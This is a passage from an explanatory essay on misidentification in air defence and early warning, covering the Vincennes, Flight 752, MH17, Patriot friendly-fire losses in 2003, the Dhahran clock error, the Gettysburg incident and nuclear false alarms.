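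Two members of the crew remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, close to the A-6's and well above the airliner's 380. Both also remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the tapes show the airliner at that height only as it fell, about 33 seconds after the missiles hit it. The remembered figures may therefore describe the wreck, which makes them weaker evidence for the track-number explanation. Another operator also recalled 7,800 feet, at a distance of ten miles, and told the inquiry, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind."

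In *Machine Failing*, Ding traces the error to the 1970s, when the contractor RCA was designing the Aegis displays. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of such equipment, wanted an indicator showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but he lost the argument with his superiors. Operators therefore had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the change in their heads or on paper during combat. Jaffe says that RCA wrote the software specification and sent it to the Navy, which responded with one meeting of a few hours. By the time sailors could try the system, a basic change to the display would have been difficult and expensive.

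The official findings give this explanation some support. The large screen could not show altitude, so the captain had to look at a small readout or ask someone. Crowe recommended a display that would mark a contact as ascending or descending, and the Navy later tested an arrow for that purpose in its research on decision-making under stress. A missing indicator makes an error more likely, but that doesn't prove it caused this one. The coordinator only had to notice that 12,000 is more than 11,000. Jaffe's account is also a recollection, and Ding uses it to support a general theory about how the Pentagon buys software.

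These explanations are compatible. A wrong readout for 4474 could have led the crew to think the aircraft was descending, the F-14 label could have made that believable, and a clearer display could have corrected the mistake. Ding considers the track-number explanation possible and says that, if it is true, the designers should have included an alert for when the system changed a number. There is no recording of the voice circuits and no record of the senior officers' consoles, so nobody can now say which explanations are right.

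### Ukraine International 752: the misaligned launcher

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterattack, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and stationed mobile launchers around Tehran, but the city's international airport stayed open. A little over four hours later, a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range launcher with its own radars and a crew of three or four, shot down Flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board.

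Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit Flight 752, and then blamed human error. Its accident investigators published a final report in March 2021, and three months later a team of officials responded in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). The two reports agree on most of the timing. The airliner took off at 06:12. At 06:13:56 the launcher's operator detected it and classed it as a threat. At 06:14:19, according to Iran, he tried to report it to a coordination centre that had to approve any launch, but the message did not get through. He fired at 06:14:39, 43 seconds after detecting it, and again half a minute later, after seeing that the first missile had not destroyed the target. The aircraft crashed at 06:18:23.

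Iran says the mistake happened because the crew had not aligned the launcher properly with north. Its *Factual Report* of July 2020 put the error at 107 degrees and, according to DW, said that this "initiated a hazard chain". The final report changed the figure to 105 degrees. World of Aviation reported that the airliner was flying on a heading of 309 degrees, roughly north-west, while the launcher's system showed 056 degrees, roughly north-east, a difference of 107 degrees. The airliner leaving Tehran's airport therefore seemed to be approaching the capital from the south-west, the direction of Iraq, from which the crew expected American cruise missiles.

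The Canadian team thought a misalignment of this size was likely, and its experts found it conceivable that an operator had introduced the error. However, the team rejected most of the conclusions Iran drew from the misalignment.

| Iran's account | The Canadian team's assessment |
|---|---|
| The misalignment arose when the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 04:54. | A launcher would probably drive such a short distance under its own power, and would not normally need realignment afterwards. |
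| The launcher was on standby until 06:07. | This is hard to believe of a unit on the highest alert. It was probably operating for about six hours. |
| The operator called for approval, but the message failed. | The team could not confirm that he called. An overloaded network is plausible, and there is no evidence of jamming. |
| He fired without permission. | The team found nothing to contradict this. |
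| The operator's errors caused the shootdown. | His commanders should have noticed the misalignment, and the authorities should have closed the airspace or warned airlines. |

The misalignment made the airliner appear to be flying in the wrong direction, but it should not have affected the speed or climb that the radar measured, and the aircraft was taking off normally. The Government of Canada report leaves open whether the operator could see this clearly, because nobody outside Iran knows how precisely his display showed altitude. A Tor cannot easily distinguish an airliner from a cruise missile by itself. The Russian IFF equipment on such launchers may use a different radio band from civil transponders, in which case an airliner's transponder cannot reply to it. The launcher also has a television camera that might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, but Iran has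 not disclosed whether the operator used it.

Whether the launcher was on standby matters because earlier flights could have revealed its misalignment. Nine airliners left the same airport that morning before Flight 752, four of them between 05:00 and 05:39, after the launcher had supposedly been moved. If the launcher was operating, all four would also have seemed to come from the wrong direction. Under the procedure Iran describes, the operator would have asked his command about each one, and somebody should have noticed that his directions did not match those of other radars. If the launcher was on standby, nobody had that chance, and more of the blame falls on the operator. Iran has not released the launcher's recordings or any other evidence that could settle whether it was on standby.

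The Canadian team also inferred that there were "very likely multiple interactions" between the operator and his command because the rules required them, but it cites no record of any. The team had no access to the operator or the launcher, and Iranian bulldozers had cleared the crash site within hours. It relied partly on classified intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

Iran's one precaution for departing flights was to require military approval for each take-off, so that its air defences would not mistake an airliner for a target. By Iran's own account, the request for Flight 752 reached a joint civil and military centre at 05:54, and that centre also received civilian radar data. Some part of the armed forces therefore knew which aircraft was about to take off, and when. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian report, notes that Iran's final report does not establish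 whether anyone passed this information to the launcher or to the unit directly above it. Iran's investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their remit.

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force responsible, said that the operator had ten seconds to decide and chose wrongly. In Iran's later timeline, the operator had 43 seconds from detection to launch, though Hajizadeh may have meant only the last part of that period. The crew of the Vincennes had much longer and one of the most advanced radars in the world, but made the same kind of mistake. In both cases somebody had correct information about the aircraft, but the person who fired did not get it or did not use it.

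### Malaysia Airlines 17, Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 and aircraft taken for drones

Iran Air 655 was the deadliest shootdown of an airliner until July 2014, when a missile from a Russian-made Buk launcher destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. Dutch investigators identified the type of missile, and an international criminal inquiry traced the launch to a field in territory held by Russian-backed separatists. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for helping to bring in the launcher. The court accepted that the crew had probably meant to hit a Ukrainian military aircraft. No member of the crew has given a public account, so it is not known what they saw on their radar or whether someone else told them what the target was.

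Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, on 25 December 2024 while Russian forces were defending the area against Ukrainian drones. Explosions damaged its controls. The pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea to Kazakhstan, where it crashed near Aktau, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Kazakhstan leads the accident investigation, and Azerbaijani prosecutors opened a separate criminal case. Kazakhstan's preliminary report, published in February 2025, described damage from metal objects that struck the aircraft from outside but did not identify their source. In October 2025 President Putin told Azerbaijan's president that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the airliner during an attempt to stop Ukrainian drones.

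Putin's statement establishes whose missiles they were, but not what went wrong. If the missiles were aimed at a drone and exploded near the airliner by chance, the failure was firing in airspace that an airliner was using, and nobody misidentified the airliner. If a crew or its software mistook the airliner for a drone, this was a false positive like the others. Neither the preliminary report nor Putin's account includes the radar data needed to determine which happened.

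More recently, people reportedly mistook aircraft for drones at Borris in Denmark in September 2025, Kolomna near Moscow in March 2026 and Beit El in the West Bank in May 2026. The causes of these incidents should not be treated as established. To learn anything about classifiers from such an incident, one would need to know whether a radar operator, a soldier with a rifle or software made the first mistake.

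### Did a machine make the identification?

A machine's own classification does not appear to have been the deciding factor in any publicly documented airliner loss, but this conclusion is tentative. The table sets out what is known about the four losses.

| Flight | What the equipment supplied | Who or what misidentified the aircraft | What is not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Correct altitude, speed and civil code, plus a stray military IFF reply on a separate indicator | The identification supervisor called it an F-14, and the captain accepted this | Why the crew reported a descent |
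| Ukraine International 752 | A track with its direction wrong by about 105 degrees | The launcher's operator, according to Iran | What his display showed, and what his commanders knew |
| Malaysia Airlines 17 | A radar target | Probably the launcher's crew or whoever directed them | Who identified the target, and on what evidence |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | Not public | Possibly nobody, if the missiles were aimed at a drone | What the crew and its software took the airliner for |

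The statement holds for Iran Air 655, where the equipment could not label an aircraft as an airliner. It also holds for Ukraine International 752 if Iran's account of the operator is right. The public record has too little detail to show whether it holds for the other two flights. A Soviet fighter pilot shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983 on orders from the ground, so that case is not a counterexample either.

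The closest case to a counterexample is Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, which crashed into the Black Sea in October 2001 with 78 people on board. By the usual account, Ukrainian forces fired a long-range S-200 missile at a target drone during an exercise, another missile destroyed the drone first, and the S-200 homed in on the airliner far beyond it. No person had chosen the airliner as a target. But the missile's guidance was following a radar reflection and did not classify the aircraft, so whether this is a counterexample depends on how strictly one reads "classification".

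Software also contributed to the errors people made, so investigators who ask only who labelled the aircraft "hostile" will miss part of the cause. The Vincennes's equipment displayed a transponder reply from one place beside a marker in another, and may have reassigned the airliner's old track number to a different aircraft without alerting the crew. A Tor's software selects which radar contacts to display as targets, using criteria that Iran has not published.

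The two well-documented cases also provide little evidence about the safety of automated classification. Even if machine errors caused half of all such losses, there would be a 25% chance that neither case involved one. In the older systems, people identified aircraft types, so the software had little chance to get them wrong. The Patriot batteries used in 2003 did classify aircraft by software and made fatal errors, but few airliners were flying in that war zone.

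## The combat record: friendly aircraft hit and attacks missed

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as missiles and the crews believed it, whereas on the Vincennes a sailor had misidentified an airliner as an F-14. The two Patriot shootdowns are the clearest public cases of a false positive that began with a machine's classification.

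According to the Defense Science Board, the batteries were not assigned to defend against aircraft. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. If the software had labelled either aircraft as an aircraft, the crew would have had no reason to fire on it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against the friendly aircraft. Ding's *Machine Failing* counts 12 engagements, three of them (25%) friendly fire, but the third was an American F-16 firing on a Patriot battery and should not be counted as a Patriot engagement. Both percentages depend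 on how many missiles Iraq fired, so neither is an error rate for the classifier. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2%.

### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the aircraft began to descend, the display at a Patriot battery showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the track's IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

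The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), named eight contributory factors, starting with the classification rules. The Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the software applied them correctly when it classified a Tornado descending towards its base as one of these missiles. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

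The Tornado should have answered the IFF query. Ground crew had checked its encrypted transponder before the engines started, but the investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. They thought the transponder's power supply had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but the Tornado's crew could use it only if they knew about the failure. The Patriot battery could also have queried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Loading them might not have helped, because a power failure could have stopped the Tornado from answering either type of query.

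The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the surrounding air traffic. The inquiry thought that fuller information would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

According to the inquiry, the aircraft would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the software would have reclassified it once its flight path changed. But the Army taught Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. This crew had followed its rules of engagement. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).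 Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British inquiry accepted that the transponder had failed but also partly blamed the Patriot's criteria, rules and training.

### The F/A-18 and the false missile track

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look at each target. The software stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed.

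On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to their carrier when the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The director did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire without further orders. The interceptor that launched was a newer type that uses its own seeker as it approaches the target. The seeker locked onto one of the F/A-18s, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

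Central Command gave a different account, according to a 2004 news article in the AI Incident Database. It said a Patriot battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the headquarters, which then designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Unlike in Hawley's account, where the system tracked an object that did not exist, here it misclassified a real one. The two accounts may be compatible. Ding reports that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. The F/A-18 could therefore have caused the false track and also been close enough for the seeker to find. The cause matters to engineers because a system that is better at telling aircraft from missiles might still show false tracks created by interference.

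An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubts they knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

False missile tracks were a wider problem. Another 2004 article in the AI Incident Database describes crews who saw spurious ballistic missiles on their displays and wondered whether they were real. It also covers the F-16 incident, two days after the Tornado's loss. The F-16's pilot was warned that a radar had targeted the aircraft, assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. This time the pilot made the wrong identification, prompted by a Patriot radar locking on to a friendly aircraft.

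### Complexity, training or procurement

The Defense Science Board found several weaknesses common to the incidents. Encrypted IFF performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share tracks as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Operating procedures were too automatic for the conditions in Iraq. The Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

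Hawley traces the automatic mode back to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Its designers could accept a high risk of error because they expected to use it only in a nuclear war. Patriot used some of Safeguard's engagement logic but operated much lower, among aircraft. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came to trust the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this reliance on automation. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

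Researchers disagree about which cause matters most. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with many interacting parts and little time to correct mistakes, because nobody can foresee every combination. His argument fits the F/A-18 incident, which required a false track, a misunderstood order, an automatic mode and a seeker that found the wrong object. It fits the Tornado incident less well. Ding points out that operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor told its crews.

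Poor training is another possible explanation. Hawley's 2007 report describes an Army that put inexperienced people in key positions, judged them by how well they performed routine drills and taught them to trust the software without question. Ding doubts that better operators would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information when deciding whether to overrule the system. This argument is persuasive when an operator has to prove the software wrong, but the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew would probably have avoided shooting down the Tornado just by waiting, and crews can be trained to wait.

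Ding emphasises procurement most. He argues that, as with Aegis, operators could try the software from Raytheon, the main contractor, only after changes had become expensive. Hawley agrees that this process was a serious obstacle. It can explain why the software had such broad criteria and why the automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene, but not the missing IFF codes or the communications equipment that had not arrived. The Army also had test results showing the fault and fielded the system anyway, so the lack of feedback was not the whole problem.

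The three explanations overlap, and two shootdowns are too few to rank them. Hawley observed in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of upgraded Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script. This is the best evidence that the problem went beyond one campaign.

### The clock error at Dhahran

The same system had also missed a real attack. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the area did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the computer measured time.

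After the radar detected a possible Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The radar then processed echoes only from the range gate, a small region around that point. If the object appeared there, the software confirmed it as a Scud. An error in the time therefore put the range gate in the wrong place.

The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. Each tick lost about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million ticks, so the loss was:

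3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

At about 2,000 metres a second, the speed implied by GAO's figures, a Scud travels 687 metres in that time. (Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres.)

| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
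| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Israeli data had shown that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. The error grew steadily, so it would reach 50% after about 20 hours, after which the system could not track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its range gate had shifted by about five times the tolerable amount.

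People had several chances to prevent this. The Israeli data reached the Patriot's project office on 11 February, and the office released corrected software five days later. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but did not specify how long. Officials had not worked out the 20-hour limit from the data, and assumed nobody ran a battery for that long. The Army had designed the Patriot to move every few hours in a European war, but in Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place to guard bases. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

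The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack. According to Army documents reported in The Seattle Times' *Patriot missiles tragic failure might have been averted* (1991), it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, so it may have been in the country when the Scud struck.

The failure at Dhahran happened during tracking, before anyone had to decide whether a target was a threat or a harmless aircraft. Lowering the decision threshold would not have helped, because the software never confirmed a track to which it could apply the threshold. The operators also had no classification to question. Such an error would be hard for a human supervisor to catch, because the display shows no alert.

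The Patriot may have missed many more Scuds in 1991. Hawley refers to a long dispute in which critics such as the physicist Theodore Postol argued from video footage that the interceptors seldom destroyed their targets. If they were right, the system mostly recognised the missiles correctly but failed to hit them.

### The Stark and the port of Shuaiba

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet flying down the Gulf fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the US frigate Stark, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft and knew it was Iraqi. The officers did not expect an attack because Iraqi pilots regularly flew there to attack ships trading with Iran and had not attacked the US Navy. The ship's Phalanx gun was not in automatic mode, and a lookout saw the first missile only seconds before it struck.

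The mistake was about intent, not identity, and the assumption behind it had been correct on every earlier flight. Iraq apologised and said that its pilot had made an error, but American investigators never interviewed him. If Iraq's account was true, the pilot had himself misidentified an American warship as a target.

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran, an Iranian drone hit a US tactical operations centre at the port of Shuaiba in Kuwait. It killed six American soldiers, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. Public accounts do not explain why the drone got through. The defenders may not have detected it, may have taken it for something harmless, or may have recognised it and failed to stop it. Only the first two would make it a missed threat, meaning a detection or classification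 error.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about seven the next morning, Kuwaiti time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, one at each jet. The Journal cited three people familiar with the first findings, and Reuters could not confirm the account, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*.

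This was almost certainly friendly fire. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service lists all three jets as friendly-fire losses. The reason for the mistake is much less clear. Antena 3, citing the Journal's sources, reports that the Kuwaitis were on high alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. This does not establish whether the pilot, a ground controller or software made the identification. A former US fighter pilot quoted by NDTV found the case "perplexing", because a pilot on an air defence mission should first query the other aircraft's transponder. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es' transponders were working.

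### The Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

The Navy has published far more about the cruiser Gettysburg, which shot down an American F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The jet was approaching the carrier Harry S. Truman after refuelling other aircraft. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the Super Hornet for another cruise missile. Both airmen saw the interceptor turn towards them and ejected.

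About a minute later, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at a second Super Hornet. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, according to Task & Purpose.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently. It sometimes showed old replies or did not show the newest encrypted ones, and the people on watch did not know. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had also been dropping out. The ship had restricted its main radar while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites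 one account in which the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

The crew had trained too little with the ships and aircraft around them. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes. During the engagement, the crew either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The U.S. Navy listed a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision firmly enough. The investigators judged the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent" on the information available to him.

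A Navy officer told The War Zone that the software fault affecting IFF existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, and no other ship is publicly known to have shot down a friendly jet there in this period, so the fault alone was not enough to cause a shootdown. It removed the evidence that would have identified the jets as friendly, and a tired or poorly coordinated crew had to notice that this evidence was missing. It is unclear from public accounts whether the ship's software or a sailor first labelled the Super Hornet a missile, so the case is weaker evidence about automatic classification than the Tornado case.

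### The F-16 near Hormuz

The most recent case is an F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Its pilot ejected near Oman, and a drone boat picked him up. Two days later, Central Command attributed the loss in a preliminary finding to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Iran's military headquarters had already blamed another F-16, citing its own air defences, according to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*.

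"Incorrect targeting" could mean that the other pilot mistook the F-16 for an Iranian aircraft or drone, or that the pilot fired at a real drone and the missile then followed the F-16. IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that escorting ships through the strait means flying close to drones and missiles, so "it's hard to tell what's what", and that near misses between friendly forces are common. Either error fits that description. There is no public evidence so far that automated classification played a part.

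### Does a missed attack lead to the next false positive?

Under the rule for setting a decision threshold, a crew that has just suffered an attack should fire on weaker evidence, because it has reason to expect more attacks and to fear missing another.

The attack on the Stark and the loss of Iran Air 655 seem to follow this pattern. After the Stark was hit, the Navy revised its rules of engagement in the Gulf to stress that a captain need not let an attacker fire first. Less than 14 months after that attack, the captain of the Vincennes fired at an aircraft that had not attacked him, and the American inquiry listed the Stark's losses among the reasons for his decision.

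It is harder to show that the Vincennes's captain would have held fire if the Stark had not been attacked. The Navy's inquiry into the Stark had concluded that the old rules already allowed the ship to defend itself, so the revision may have changed captains' attitudes more than their powers. The frigate Sides was in the same waters in July 1988, with the same recent history, and its captain judged the airliner harmless. The two ships differed more clearly in the gunfight and the false F-14 report than in their memory of the Stark. At more than 1,000 commercial flights a week, roughly 59,000 crossed the Gulf area between the attack on the Stark and the shootdown, and American forces shot down one. One shootdown is too few to show whether the risk per flight had doubled or stayed the same.

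In Kuwait the interval was much shorter, about a day, but the evidence for a connection is weaker. Kuwaiti forces were reportedly on high alert, and the deaths at Shuaiba may have contributed to that. However, Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, which would have alarmed any air force even if every earlier drone had been shot down. The soldiers killed were American, while the pilot who reportedly fired was Kuwaiti, and no public evidence shows what he knew about the strike on the port or whether his orders changed after it.

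When friendly fire follows an attack that got through, the timing may well be a coincidence, because attacks often get through in wartime. If one got through on a third of all days, a third of friendly-fire incidents would come the day after such an attack even if the two were unrelated. On 20 March 2003, an Iraqi cruise missile landed near a US Marine camp in Kuwait, three days before the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. But the software classified the Tornado using criteria based on a worldwide list of missiles, not on that week's attacks. The Gettysburg's crew fired on friendly jets although no Houthi missile had hit a ship in its group, so an attack in progress seems to be enough to lead to friendly fire.

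The two sequences therefore support the claim that a missed attack can help cause a later false positive. The case is reasonably good for the Vincennes and speculative for Kuwait. The sequences cannot show how large the effect is or how often it occurs, partly because people notice the pairs that fit. The missed attack at Dhahran, for example, led to no known Patriot shootdown of a friendly aircraft, although the war ended three days later, leaving little time for one. A proper test would compare near misses after attacks that got through with near misses after similar attacks that the defenders stopped. Armed forces probably hold the necessary records but have not released them.

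The reverse sequence, in which a false positive makes commanders more cautious, is better documented. After Patriots shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to request approval, so the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas the Patriots were defending.

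## False alarms in nuclear early-warning systems

Nuclear early-warning systems had produced many false alarms before the false missile track that led to the F/A-18's loss in 2003. No government is known to have launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm. These systems only warn a country's leaders that missiles seem to be on the way, and the leaders decide whether to retaliate.

### Two kinds of sensor and three kinds of conference

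*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described the American system for the Senate. Satellites look for the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars then track the missile. Engineers call this "dual phenomenology", meaning confirmation by two sensors that depend on different physical effects. The two kinds of sensor share few causes of error. For example, sunlight can look like engine heat in satellite data but returns no radar echo, while space debris returns an echo but has no burning engine.

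Confirming an attack takes time, however. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes a plan for northern radars that would give at least 15 minutes' warning, so a government that waited for these radars to confirm an attack might lose half the flight time. Missiles launched from submarines can arrive much sooner.

NORAD collected the data in Colorado and sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, and to the Pentagon's command centre and a reserve centre in Maryland. If anything looked odd, duty officers at the four command posts held a missile display conference. A possible threat led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders and started precautions such as launching command aircraft. The last step was a missile attack conference with the president.

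| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences about possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers held about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980, an increase that Hart and Goldwater did not explain. Every routine conference followed a real physical signal or a change to the sensors. The conference figures exclude computer and communications faults, which NORAD estimated at two or three a year, though nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

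GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. This is probably a mistake, because NORAD's log, *3/6 June False Indications*, records only a missile display conference that day.

The next table outlines the best-known alarms. The American entries for 1979 and 1980 are based mostly on official records, while the Soviet and Russian entries are based largely on participants' later accounts.

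| Date | What the system reported | How far the alert went | Duration | What showed it to be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | A missile attack, from radar echoes off the Moon | NORAD | Brief | Unclear |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, from test data | Threat assessment conference; fighters and the president's command aircraft took off | About six minutes, according to the Pentagon | Satellites and radars detected nothing |
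| 3 June 1980 | Between 2 and 2,020 missiles, from a failed chip | Threat assessment conference; bomber crews started their engines | 33 minutes | Sensors detected nothing, and the command posts' displays disagreed |
| 6 June 1980 | Between 6 and 2,020 missiles, from the same fault | Missile display conference; bomber crews started their engines | 17 minutes | As on 3 June |
| 26 September 1983 | Five missiles, from a Soviet satellite | Soviet warning chain | Minutes | An officer's judgement, then silence from the radars |
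| 25 January 1995 | A real rocket that resembled a submarine's missile | President Yeltsin, by his own account | Minutes | Its path led away from Russia |

### The Moon, a falling rocket and a Soviet exercise

The 1960 alarm came from a new radar at Thule, in Greenland. According to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), NORAD received signals of a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9%. Nobody could have checked that figure against real attacks, because there had been none. The radar had detected echoes from the Moon. A pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. If the radar has sent more pulses by then, its computer can match the late echo to a recent pulse and place the Moon a few thousand kilometres away.

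The main official source is *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), a secret history by the Institute for Defense Analyses. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which published parts of it, reports that the staff quickly understood the alarm was false, but does not give a time or explain what convinced them. Popular accounts add that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that week, which made an attack implausible.

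The lack of confirmation from a second radar helped contain a false alarm on 3 October 1979. At about four in the morning, a radar on the American west coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was a rocket body falling out of orbit. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call and described it in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have brought in Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officer considered doing so but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom could have put the president on the line at once, but he wrote that the data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision.

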